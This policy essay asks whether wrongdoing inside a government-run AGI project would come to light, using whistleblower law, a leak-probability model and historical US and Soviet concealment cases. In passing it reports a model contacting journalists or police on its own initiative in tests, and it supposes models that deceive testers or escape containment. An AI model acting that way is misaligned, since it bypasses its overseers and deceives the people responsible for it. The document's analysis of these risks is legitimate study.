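The Espionage Act of 1917 is the main American law against disclosing defence secrets. It makes it a crime to give national defence information to someone not entitled to it, if the leaker has reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison. The Act predates the modern classification system and makes no exception for disclosures that serve the public. Courts have generally treated a leaker's good motives as irrelevant to guilt. In 2018 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to five years and three months in prison for mailing one classified report on Russian election interference to a news website.

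The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees of intelligence agencies a lawful way to tell Congress about an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse, a breach of the law or a false statement to Congress. The employee first takes the complaint to an inspector general, who investigates the agency from within the executive branch and has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the employee may approach the committees directly, but only after giving notice and following the agency head's instructions on security.

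Differences of opinion about public policy do not count as urgent concerns. An engineer on an AGI project might believe that her managers were about to train a dangerously capable model, but if they had the legal authority to do it and had lied to nobody, they could call her complaint a disagreement about policy.

The 1998 Act did not forbid reprisals. President Obama banned them by directive in 2012 and Congress did so by statute in 2014, though it left enforcement to the president rather than the courts. An agency's head can also keep a complaint from reaching Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The inspector general told the committees that it existed,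 newspapers reported the dispute, and the complaint was public within seven weeks. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, spent longer trying the lawful channels. He believed the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer, a system for sifting intercepted communications that it was paying contractors to develop, when its own staff had built a cheaper one that better protected Americans' privacy. From 2001 he complained to his superiors, spoke to the staff of congressional committees and helped an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general. The resulting report, finished in December 2004, criticised the agency's use of its resources, but the public could not read even a censored version until 2011.

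Drake then talked to a reporter at the Baltimore Sun, which in 2006 published articles about waste at the agency. He has always said he gave her nothing classified. FBI agents searched his house in 2007 while looking for the source of a different story, the New York Times report on warrantless wiretapping. In 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten counts, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. Shortly before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer. By then he had lost his career, and he was sentenced to a year's probation.

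Prosecutors charged Drake over documents they said he had kept, not for complaining to the inspector general, so his case does not prove that using lawful channels leads to prosecution. But his complaint produced a report that voters could not see, and they learned about the waste from the newspaper. An AGI engineer who knew about his case would have good reason to doubt that an internal complaint would reach the public, and to fear the consequences of going to a reporter.

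### Staff at private AI companies

Employees of private AI companies usually risk their jobs and money rather than prison. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

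The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, would close part of that gap by protecting people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Federal employees already have a similar standard under the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, though that law leaves out the intelligence agencies. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an imaginary employee who warned the government before an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee.

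Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the AI whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and although Grassley is a Republican, the bill has had Democratic co-sponsors from the start.

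State whistleblower laws vary widely. Most protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's goes further, according to Sayidali and colleagues. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, protects warnings about a catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who warned of a smaller accident would need protection from another law. Congress might also override the states. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of advanced AI, would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting it to displace only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

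If a government-run project absorbed these companies, the Espionage Act would cover much of what their staff know. Grassley's bill is an employment law that would forbid employers to punish whistleblowers, but it would not give a defence to someone who took classified information to a newspaper. Staff's legal protections would also depend on where Congress put the project. Staff in a civilian department could rely on the 1989 Act when they reported a danger to an inspector general, while staff in an intelligence agency would have only the narrower procedure that Drake's successors use. Neither group could lawfully give classified information to the press.

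### How the number of insiders affects exposure

Most people expect a secret to be harder to keep when more people know it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, expressed this expectation as a formula to test whether supposed hoaxes, such as a faked Moon landing, could have stayed hidden.

Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any one year. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the rate at which fatal leaks occur. If they occur at random, the chance of exposure by year t is:

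1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was, then worked backwards. For the NSA's PRISM internet surveillance program, he used 30,000 insiders and six years, which gives about 4.1 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives 4.2 in a million, using 6,700 insiders and 25 years. The FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence gives 245 in a million, because he counted only 500 insiders over six years. He chose the lowest figure to favour the secret-keepers.

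The table shows the chance of exposure within five years, using Grimes's formula. The first results column uses his preferred p, rounded to 4 in a million, and the second uses the FBI figure.

| People who know the secret | p = 4 in a million | p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 43% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |

The 43 percent figure mostly restates Grimes's starting assumption, which was that a secret shared by 30,000 people had a 50 percent chance of exposure after six years. The formula was bound to give a slightly lower figure after five. The results for smaller groups are real extrapolations, but they depend heavily on p. With 1,000 insiders, the secret is very likely to stay hidden at the lower value of p and will probably come out at the higher one.

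Three cases are too few to settle which value is closer. All three also came to light, which biases p upwards. Grimes acknowledges this, but argues that his generous counts of insiders more than make up for it. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. If only 3,000 of them knew about the program, p would be ten times as high. Nobody can say which bias is larger without knowing how many programs remain secret. Within days of the paper's publication, critics in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) attacked the equations and called the input values unsupportable.

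The formula also assumes that people leak independently and at the same rate every year. In practice, one person's disclosure can encourage others, and one prosecution can frighten a whole office. According to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when an insider risks little and gains a lot by exposing it. On that view, p depends on the law and the workplace. Prosecuting people like Drake would lower it, and a whistleblower law that people trusted would raise it.

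Another problem with Grimes's formula is that most leaks do not expose a secret. If the Manhattan Project's 1,500 leaks were spread over three years and 130,000 workers, the yearly rate was nearly four per thousand people, about a thousand times Grimes's p. The secret survived because few of those workers knew what they were building and because editors cooperated. So p has to be the chance that someone discloses a fact that matters, a journalist understands and publishes it, and other people can check it. The formula also leaves out discovery by outsiders, so the total chance of exposure is higher than the formula gives.

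### When machines do the research

A government-run AGI project might need far fewer insiders than the Manhattan Project did. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, the project could run with only a small group setting its aims and guarding its computers. Fewer people could leak, and fewer would have to agree to the work. Engineers who refuse an order or resign together can slow a program even if they never speak to a reporter, but they lose that power once managers no longer need their labour.

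Grimes (2016) explains in *Correction* that the original formula mishandles a shrinking staff. It applies the latest number of insiders to the whole period, so the chance that somebody has already exposed the secret could appear to fall over time. The corrected version adds up the risk from each moment. If a project starts with 5,000 insiders and halves that number every year, it has about 156 left after five years. With p at 4 in a million, the original formula gives a 0.3 percent chance of exposure by then, and the corrected one gives 2.7 percent. If all 5,000 people had stayed, the chance would have been 9.4 percent.

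Even the corrected figure may be too reassuring. Former employees can disclose only what they saw before they left, and the gravest decisions would probably come late, when the models were most capable. If a model deceived its testers in year five, and only the remaining 156 people knew, the chance that one of them would expose it within the next five years would be about 0.3 percent, or 17 percent at the FBI rate. The people who stayed longest might also be the most committed to the project, which would push their p towards the lower end.

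However, a small staff is harder to divide into compartments, so each person would know more than a typical worker at Los Alamos did. A disclosure from someone who had seen both the test results and the military plans would be much more informative than gossip about explosions. Any one leak would therefore be more likely to expose the project, perhaps much more likely, though nobody has the data to estimate the difference. To offset a fall from 5,000 insiders to 156, the average person's chance of exposing the secret would have to be about 32 times as high.

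AI systems can leave detailed logs of their instructions and actions, which might replace some of the lost human witnesses. An investigator might learn more from these logs than from the memories of a few officials. But logs are official records, so they would help only if the project kept them and somebody outside had the right to read them, and the people with the most to hide might decide both. In 2005 CIA officials destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, and a special prosecutor later brought no charges over it.

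An AI system might even report wrongdoing on its own initiative. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model had sometimes emailed journalists or the police about apparent crimes in tests, when testers gave it the tools to do so and told it to act boldly. This is very weak evidence that a model would expose a real secret program, because the crimes were invented and a classified network would probably have no connection to a newsroom. The project's managers would also have strong reasons to train such behaviour out, some of them good, since the model could be mistaken or an enemy could deceive it with forged evidence. An editor who received its message would also have trouble telling whether the documents were real.

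## How long exposure and correction took in democracies

Grimes's formula gives only a probability of exposure. The dates of real cases show how long exposure took, and how long it then took for anything to change. The eight cases below all come from the United States, where most proposals for a government-run AGI project originate. Six are secret programs that became scandals. Lists of scandals tend to favour secrets that lasted a long time, so the other two are harms that came out quickly: the fallout from a hydrogen bomb test in 1954 and American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq.

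### Eight cases and their dates

The table shows when each case began, when the first checkable public account appeared, when the president or an executive agency first confirmed the main facts, and when the first binding change was made. A criminal conviction counts as a binding change, but ending a program before it was exposed does not, because officials who quietly drop a program have not answered to anyone.

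| Case | Start | First checkable account | Official admission | Binding change | Exposure lag (years) | Correction lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | Apr 1945 | Feb 1976 | Dec 1993 | Nov 1996, payments for victims | 30.8 | 51.6 |
| SHAMROCK (copying of telegrams) | Aug 1945 | Aug 1975 | None; a Senate committee published the facts in Nov 1975 | Oct 1978, surveillance law | 30.0 | 33.2 |
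| MKULTRA (CIA drug experiments) | Apr 1953 | Jun 1975 | Jun 1975 | Feb 1976, presidential order | 22.2 | 22.8 |
| Castle Bravo fallout | Mar 1954 | Mar 1954 | Mar 1954 | Jan 1955, payment to Japan | 0.0 (two weeks) | 0.8 |
| Warrantless wiretapping | Oct 2001 | Dec 2005 | Dec 2005 | Jan 2007, court supervision | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| CIA secret detention | Mar 2002 | Nov 2005 | Sep 2006 | Jan 2009, presidential order | 3.7 | 6.8 |
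| Abu Ghraib | Oct 2003 | Apr 2004 | Apr 2004 | May 2004, first conviction | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bulk telephone records | May 2006 | Jun 2013 | Jun 2013 | Jun 2015, new law | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| **Median** | | | | | **5.6** | **8.0** |

With only eight cases, the medians are sensitive to individual cases and dates. Without Castle Bravo and Abu Ghraib, they rise to 14.6 years for exposure and 16.0 for correction. They also depend on the disputed starting date of the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The surveillance court first approved the collection in May 2006, but the NSA had been doing it since October 2001 on the president's authority alone. Counting from 2001 raises the medians for all eight cases to 7.9 and 10.3 years.

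No case took between 7.1 and 22.2 years to be exposed. The three slowest all began by 1953 and came out between June 1975 and February 1976. The politics of the mid-1970s helped to expose them, so they are not independent measurements of how long secrets last.

### The Church Committee

In December 1974, four months after President Nixon resigned over Watergate, the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War. The next month the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The Senate's resolution allowed the committee to publish classified information by majority vote, a power most committees never try to use.

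The Church Committee investigated SHAMROCK, a program in which three telegraph companies gave the government copies of many international telegrams from August 1945 to May 1975, according to the committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. Snider, the committee lawyer who investigated the program, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that the first retired NSA staff he interviewed knew of no spying on Americans. In May 1975 he found that the CIA's list of its own past abuses mentioned an office in New York for copying telegrams. The NSA gave him no explanation for three months. Then somebody, probably on the committee's staff, leaked the matter to the New York Times, and the agency wanted to give its side of the story.

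President Ford telephoned senators to try to stop them from publishing the facts, and his attorney general appealed to the committee in person, but the committee voted to publish. On 6 November Church read out the report, including the companies' names, with no witnesses present because the executive had refused to send any. Snider knew of no other occasion on which a congressional committee had overridden a president's objection in this way.

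Files that reached him months later showed that officials had known of the legal risk from the start. The companies feared prosecution, and in 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal promised them protection. In 1948 he quietly asked the chairmen of the two judiciary committees to change the law. The Defense Department did not want a debate on the Senate floor, so the law stayed the same, and the copying continued for another 27 years. Each company had limited knowledge of the arrangement to two or three people. The companies had also decided at the outset to keep no documents, according to the Church Committee (1975).

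Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, when investigators were close to uncovering it. An NSA official told Snider that the program was no longer producing much of value. The lasting change was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required warrants from a new surveillance court for such interception inside the United States. Congress also set up permanent intelligence committees. Customers sued the companies, but no official faced charges.

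MKULTRA, a CIA program of research on drugs and the control of behaviour, also became public in 1975. In November 1953 CIA officers slipped LSD into the drink of Frank Olson, a civilian scientist working for the Army. Nine days later he fell to his death from a New York hotel window. His family did not learn about the drug until 1975, after a commission that President Ford had appointed described the death without naming him. Turner (1977), in *Prepared Statement of Admiral Stansfield Turner, Director of Central Intelligence*, told senators that the program's name had become public through the Olson case.

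In 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered his staff to destroy the MKULTRA files, but about 20,000 documents survived, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *CIA Director Admits Documents on Secret Drug Experiments Were Destroyed*. Turner's staff found seven boxes of them in 1977, so Congress heard much of the evidence 24 years after the program began. By then Ford had forbidden the intelligence agencies to test drugs on people without their informed consent. Congress had also paid Olson's family $750,000, but nobody could trace most of the other subjects.

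### The plutonium injections

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how much of it the body retains, because thousands of workers were handling the metal. They chose patients they expected to live less than ten years, but seven lived longer, according to the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *Markey Releases Report on Three Decades of Radiation Experiments on U.S. Citizens* (1986). The largest dose was 98 times the limit then recognised for workers. Investigators later found a record of consent for only one patient, the last to be injected.

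The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the nuclear program in January 1947 and kept the injections secret. *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in 1994, quotes an AEC declassification officer's warning that the facts could lead to a "devastating lawsuit". ACHRE found that the AEC wrote rules on patients' consent in 1947 and then declassified only the experiments that had met them, so rules meant to protect patients became a reason to hide earlier experiments that had not.

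In 1967 Patricia Durbin, a radiobiologist at Berkeley, learned that one of the patients had survived for 20 years. In 1972 she published a paper noting that four were still alive. If that counts as the first public account, the exposure lag falls to about 27 years, but the paper reached few people outside her field. Government scientists then began to examine the survivors and exhume the dead. A December 1972 memorandum barred staff from using the word "plutonium" with outsiders, and staff falsely told relatives that the injections had been a treatment. In 1974 the AEC's own inspectors found that these follow-up studies also lacked proper consent. The agency asked the four survivors' doctors to tell their patients the truth, and three did.

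The press reported the story several times with little effect. In February 1976 Arthur Kranish, publisher of the newsletter Science Trends, came across the injections in a study written for the AEC and printed the news at once. Newsweek and a wire service followed up, and then interest died. *Radiation Redux* (Puchalla, 1994) describes how this happened again in 1981, when Mother Jones reported that a clinic in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had exposed at least 89 cancer patients to large doses of radiation, many without their informed consent. Al Gore, then a congressman, held hearings, but his subcommittee concluded that it could not hold the doctors responsible.

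In October 1986 Representative Edward Markey published his staff's report on 31 experiments involving about 695 people. He had obtained the records from the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's files. He asked the department to find the subjects, check their health and compensate them. It refused the following February, saying there was no scientific reason to expect harm to anyone it was not already monitoring. The New York Times and the Los Angeles Times printed short wire-service stories on inside pages, and the Washington Post ignored the report. Markey blamed the limited coverage on Reagan administration officials, who told reporters the story was old. Others told Puchalla that editors were reluctant to damage the nuclear program during the Cold War, or distrusted Markey as a publicity seeker.

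By 1986, officials were no longer hiding the main facts. An elected committee had obtained and published the records, which could not happen in a closed regime. But the victims were still identified only by code numbers, and the executive could refuse to act without political consequences.

Eileen Welsome, a reporter on the Albuquerque Tribune, changed that by identifying patients known until then by code numbers. In 1987 she noticed a footnote about the plutonium injections while reading about an Air Force dump for irradiated animal remains. Her editors reminded her that she covered neighbourhoods, so she began the research in her own time. The Energy Department delayed or denied most of her requests for records. It removed patients' names from the documents it did release, but left the name of a small town, Italy, Texas, in one of them, as she explains in Democracy Now!'s *Plutonium Files*.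 She went there and found the widow of the patient known as Cal-3. Her series, published over three days in November 1993, told the stories of five patients. Most national newspapers again printed little or nothing.

Three weeks later the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, announced at a press conference that she would open many of her department's files. An aide who had once campaigned against nuclear weapons had shown her Welsome's articles, and she mentioned the injections briefly. The Tribune's Washington correspondent then questioned her about them, and other reporters began to listen. Within days the story was on the front page of the New York Times and on the evening news.

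O'Leary spoke nearly 18 years after Kranish's newsletter, and no court or statute forced her to. The Reagan administration had the same records in 1986 and chose differently. By O'Leary's time the Cold War had ended, she already wanted to release old secrets, and Welsome had identified some of the people affected.

ACHRE reported in October 1995, and Clinton apologised the same day. In November 1996, the Roanoke Times (1996) reported, the government agreed to pay $400,000 for each of 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium. Only one was still alive. Later settlements brought the number to 17 people and the total to about $6.5 million, the next energy secretary said at a White House briefing. A March 1997 presidential memorandum, printed in the Federal Register as *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997), ordered agencies to tighten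 the rules for secret research on people.

No doctor or official faced charges. Some victims received no compensation because the government had waited too long to disclose what had happened. ACHRE recommended payments where officials had withheld information from people to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. The Clinton administration's *Building Public Trust* reports that ACHRE found 70 subjects in this position but could identify only 18. The families of the others could not claim compensation because they did not know about the injury.

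### Wiretapping and secret prisons

The programs that followed the attacks of September 2001 became public much sooner. In October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without the warrants that the 1978 law required. Two New York Times reporters, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau, had the story by late 2004. Officials argued that publishing it would help terrorists, and the editors held it for about a year. They printed it on 16 December 2005, when Risen was about to publish a book that included it. Bush confirmed the program the next day. If the paper had published promptly, exposure would have taken about three years, and voters might have known before the presidential election of November 2004.

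In January 2007 the administration placed the surveillance under the surveillance court. In 2008 Congress legalised much of it and gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped. The correction that ends the lag in this case therefore legalised much of the surveillance and punished nobody.

The CIA began holding terrorism suspects in secret prisons in March 2002, and interrogators tortured some of them. The Washington Post reported on the prisons in November 2005. Congress forbade cruel treatment of detainees the next month, and President Bush confirmed that the prisons existed in September 2006. Despite the ban, government lawyers decided that the CIA could continue some of its methods. President Obama ended the program in January 2009, in his first week in office, so the table uses that date. A later president could have reversed his order, and Congress did not write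 firm limits on interrogation into law until November 2015.

The fullest public account, the Senate Intelligence Committee's summary of its investigation, came out in December 2014, more than twelve years after the program began. The committee found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of whom did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. No CIA officer faced charges for mistreating the detainees. John Kiriakou, a former officer who had publicly discussed the agency's use of waterboarding, went to prison for revealing a colleague's name to a reporter.

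### The telephone records

Bush's authorisation of October 2001 also let the NSA collect records of Americans' telephone calls, which listed the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not their content. From May 2006 the surveillance court approved the collection under a section of the Patriot Act that allowed investigators to demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry. The court accepted that practically everyone's call records were relevant.

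The same month, USA Today reported that the NSA was building an enormous database of calls with the companies' help. Two companies denied having contracts to supply the data, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm their involvement. Its readers had a roughly accurate picture seven years before Snowden, but no outsider could prove it, so the table does not count the article as exposure.

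Some legislators knew about the surveillance but could not lawfully disclose it. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so.

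Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 to meet journalists. On 5 June the Guardian published a surveillance court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over its call records every day. Clapper confirmed the program the next day. The published order bore the judge's signature, so denying it would have been futile. Clapper later apologised to the Senate committee for his "clearly erroneous" answer.

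Legislative change took two more years. In July 2013 the House came within 12 votes of cutting off money for the program. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, reported that it could not identify a single terrorist threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The board had no power to stop the collection, and the ruling in ACLU v. Clapper in May 2015 did not stop it either. But the Patriot Act section had an expiry date, so Congress had to vote on a replacement. The section lapsed in June 2015, and the replacement passed the next day, leaving the records with the telephone companies. The NSA's bulk collection ended that November.

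The expiry date probably made a large difference, because the program's supporters could not keep the old law just by blocking a new one. If they had blocked it, they would have lost the power altogether.

Snowden's documents also described PRISM, through which the NSA obtains foreigners' messages from American internet companies. Exposure gave voters and legislators more knowledge of the program, and after debating it, Congress renewed the law behind it in 2018 and 2024. Prosecutors charged Snowden with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. They charged none of the officials who had run the telephone program or misled Congress about it.

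### When the victims are outsiders

Secrets probably come out sooner when they harm people outside the program, who have not promised to keep them. The clearest example is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test the United States carried out at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The explosion was about two and a half times as large as predicted, and radioactive ash fell on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard that was outside the announced danger zone. The boat reached its home port on 14 March, and a Japanese newspaper reported the crew's illness two days later. Japanese doctors treated the men and Japanese scientists analysed the ash, and the American government could not order any of them to keep quiet. The boat's radio operator died in September, and in January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability.

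The same cloud reached the people of Rongelap, in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed on behalf of the United Nations. The American military took them to one of its bases. On 11 March the AEC announced that some islanders had received unexpected radiation, but that there were no burns and everyone was well. Skin burns and hair loss appeared soon afterwards. Congress did not approve compensation for Rongelap until 1964, nearly ten years after Japan was compensated. Neither the islanders nor the fishermen were party to the secret, but the fishermen had gone home to a country with its own government and press, whereas the islanders depended on the government that had harmed them for transport, medical care and information.

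Being an outsider was not enough in the other cases either. The hospital patients and the people who sent telegrams had signed no secrecy agreement, but they said nothing because they did not know that anything had happened to them.

| Case | Did the victims know of the harm? | Were they free to speak? | Exposure lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo (fishermen) | Yes | Yes | 0.0 |
| Abu Ghraib | Yes | Seldom, while in custody | 0.5 |
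| CIA secret detention | Yes | Not until release | 3.7 |
| Warrantless wiretapping | No | Yes | 4.2 |
| Bulk telephone records | No | Yes | 7.1 |
| MKULTRA | Mostly not | Yes | 22.2 |
| SHAMROCK | No | Yes | 30.0 |
| Plutonium injections | No | Yes | 30.8 |

The three cases in which victims knew of the harm came out sooner than the five in which they did not. If knowledge made no difference, only one in 56 random orderings of the eight cases would put those three first. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the cases are not a random sample and the gap between CIA detention and wiretapping is only six months. Castle Bravo was also the only case that victims themselves exposed. Prisoners at Abu Ghraib had told the Red Cross about abuse, and it complained to American commanders in confidence. The public learned of the abuse because a soldier, Joseph Darby, gave investigators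 a disc of photographs in January 2004, and CBS broadcast some of them in April. Eleven soldiers were later found guilty, but no senior commander went to prison.

Knowledge therefore seems to help most when victims can reach doctors, reporters or a government that the program does not control. The 1957 Windscale reactor fire in Britain also fits this pattern, because officials could not destroy local farmers' milk without telling them why. A program that injures people without leaving signs they can recognise faces little of this pressure, even if it injures many.

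### Programs missing from the table

The typical lag is probably longer than 5.6 years, because the table leaves out any program that is still secret. The radiation files give some idea of how many may be missing. Until late 1993 the public knew of only one deliberate, secret release of radiation into the environment, the Green Run of 1949 at the Hanford plutonium works. In December 1993 congressional auditors reported 13. The military and the Energy Department then searched their own files on the president's orders and found far more, according to ACHRE. Nobody has carried out a comparable search in most other fields of secret work.

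The sample may omit programs whose evidence was destroyed or never surfaced, and including them would lengthen the median. Investigators might have missed MKULTRA if Helms's staff had destroyed every document about it, and they might have missed the program at the New York office if nobody had mentioned that office in the CIA's list of abuses. The sample also omits secrets that leaked within a few weeks and caused little fuss, which would shorten the median. A researcher could find those leaks in newspaper archives, but nobody can list the programs that are still hidden.

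The missing cases matter most for the years since 2001, when secrets seem to have come out faster. Digital copying and a more suspicious press may well have shortened the lags, but part of the apparent improvement could come from leaving out programs that are still secret. A program that began in October 2001 and stayed hidden as long as SHAMROCK did would not be exposed until October 2031. If three programs that began in 2002 were still secret in December 2026, their exposure lags would already exceed 24 years, and including them would raise the median from 5.6 years to 22.2.

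## How democratic concealment differed from Soviet concealment

The long delays in the American cases do not by themselves show that democracies behave like closed regimes, because a closed regime might take even longer or never admit anything. Two nuclear accidents in autumn 1957 allow a comparison. One was in Britain and the other in the Soviet Union, both at military plants that made plutonium for bombs. They happened within two weeks of each other, and both forced officials to protect people living nearby, according to *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017).

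### The fire at Windscale

The Windscale works, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors called piles. On 10 October 1957 staff found uranium fuel burning in one of them. They had been heating its graphite core, as they routinely did, to release the energy that radiation stores there. They put the fire out with water the next day. Filters on the chimney caught most of the radioactive dust, but iodine-131 escaped and settled on pasture. Cows pass iodine into their milk, and it collects in the thyroid glands of people who drink it.

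Newspapers reported the Windscale fire within days. Officials banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland and poured it away for about a month. The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran the works, announced an inquiry on 15 October under Sir William Penney, who directed its weapons research. His committee interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October, according to the summary of *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

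The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the Commons on 8 November that he wanted to give the country "the fullest possible information". He presented a White Paper (a government policy document) containing what he called "a less technical version" of the findings, according to Hansard (1957). He had privately told the cabinet that publishing the original report would not be in the public interest. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reports that he ordered a rewrite after members of the Authority worried about the report's findings, and that officials tried to recover every copy. The public could not read the original until January 1988.

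Accounts of the motive differ. The Authority's secretary said in 1988 that politicians had worried mainly about American opinion. At the time of the rewrite, Macmillan was trying to restore the nuclear cooperation that Congress had ended in 1946. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a catalogue entry for a radio report, attributes the rewrite to warnings that the findings would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. Both may be true. The government gave an American atomic energy team information from the original inquiry, so it was not hiding the facts from American specialists. More probably it feared the reaction of British voters and of Congress, which would have to change the law to restore cooperation. Lowry (2017), citing an obituary of Tom Tuohy, the manager who led the firefighting, reports that officials also let the Americans think the plant's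 staff were to blame.

How much the public missed is also in dispute. In January 1988 an energy minister, Michael Spicer, told MPs that the newly released records contained nothing on the causes or effects of the fire that was not already public (Hansard (1988)). He had an interest in playing the matter down, but he had some evidence. Ten days later he pointed out that the Authority's scientists had reported the release of polonium-210, a highly toxic substance, in two scientific publications in 1958, one of them in *Nature* (Hansard (1988)). Farmers were unlikely to see those papers, however. According to the environmental group Bellona, no official estimate of the effects on local people's health appeared until 1982, when government radiation experts attributed 32 deaths and at least 260 cases of cancer to the fire. Those figures are calculated estimates, and later studies of the local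 population have not found such an increase.

Macmillan told the Commons in 1957 that there was no evidence of significant harm to any person. That was accurate in a narrow sense, since cancers caused by radiation usually take years to appear. The Labour MP Harold Davies asked him to set up a completely independent committee to investigate any future accident. Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked, in one way or another, for the Authority. A government-run AGI project that hired most of the leading researchers would likewise leave legislators with few independent experts to consult.

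Strontium-90 had also leaked from the works earlier in 1957, and one scientist had found radioactivity in the nearby village, but officials kept both facts quiet.

### The explosion near Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid radioactive waste overheated and exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the southern Urals after its cooling system failed. The plant stood in a closed city that Soviet maps did not show, so the accident took the name of the nearest town, Kyshtym. According to the Soviet account in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, the explosion left a radioactive trail 105 kilometres long and 8 to 9 kilometres wide, and officials urgently evacuated more than 10,000 people. But about 1,100 people left in the first ten days, and most of the others stayed in contaminated villages for months, some for nearly two years.

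Officials did not tell the villagers why they had to go. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* reprints some of the accounts that informants gave the CIA of what followed. One informant said that officials had burned contaminated villages and let the inhabitants take only the clothes they were wearing. Another described the town of Kamensk-Uralsky, where milk and meat shops closed as a precaution and new supplies arrived two days later. People there became hysterical with fear, and a few leading citizens angered the rest by wearing small radiation counters that nobody else could get.

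These accounts were hearsay, but they suggest that Soviet officials did try to limit some people's exposure. Health inspectors checked the food that peasants brought to market in Chelyabinsk, the regional capital. The plant had dumped waste into the Techa River, and in 1960 one informant saw signs beside it forbidding people to drink the water because it was polluted. So both governments kept contaminated food from people, but the British government also told them what had happened, and farmers could ask for compensation.

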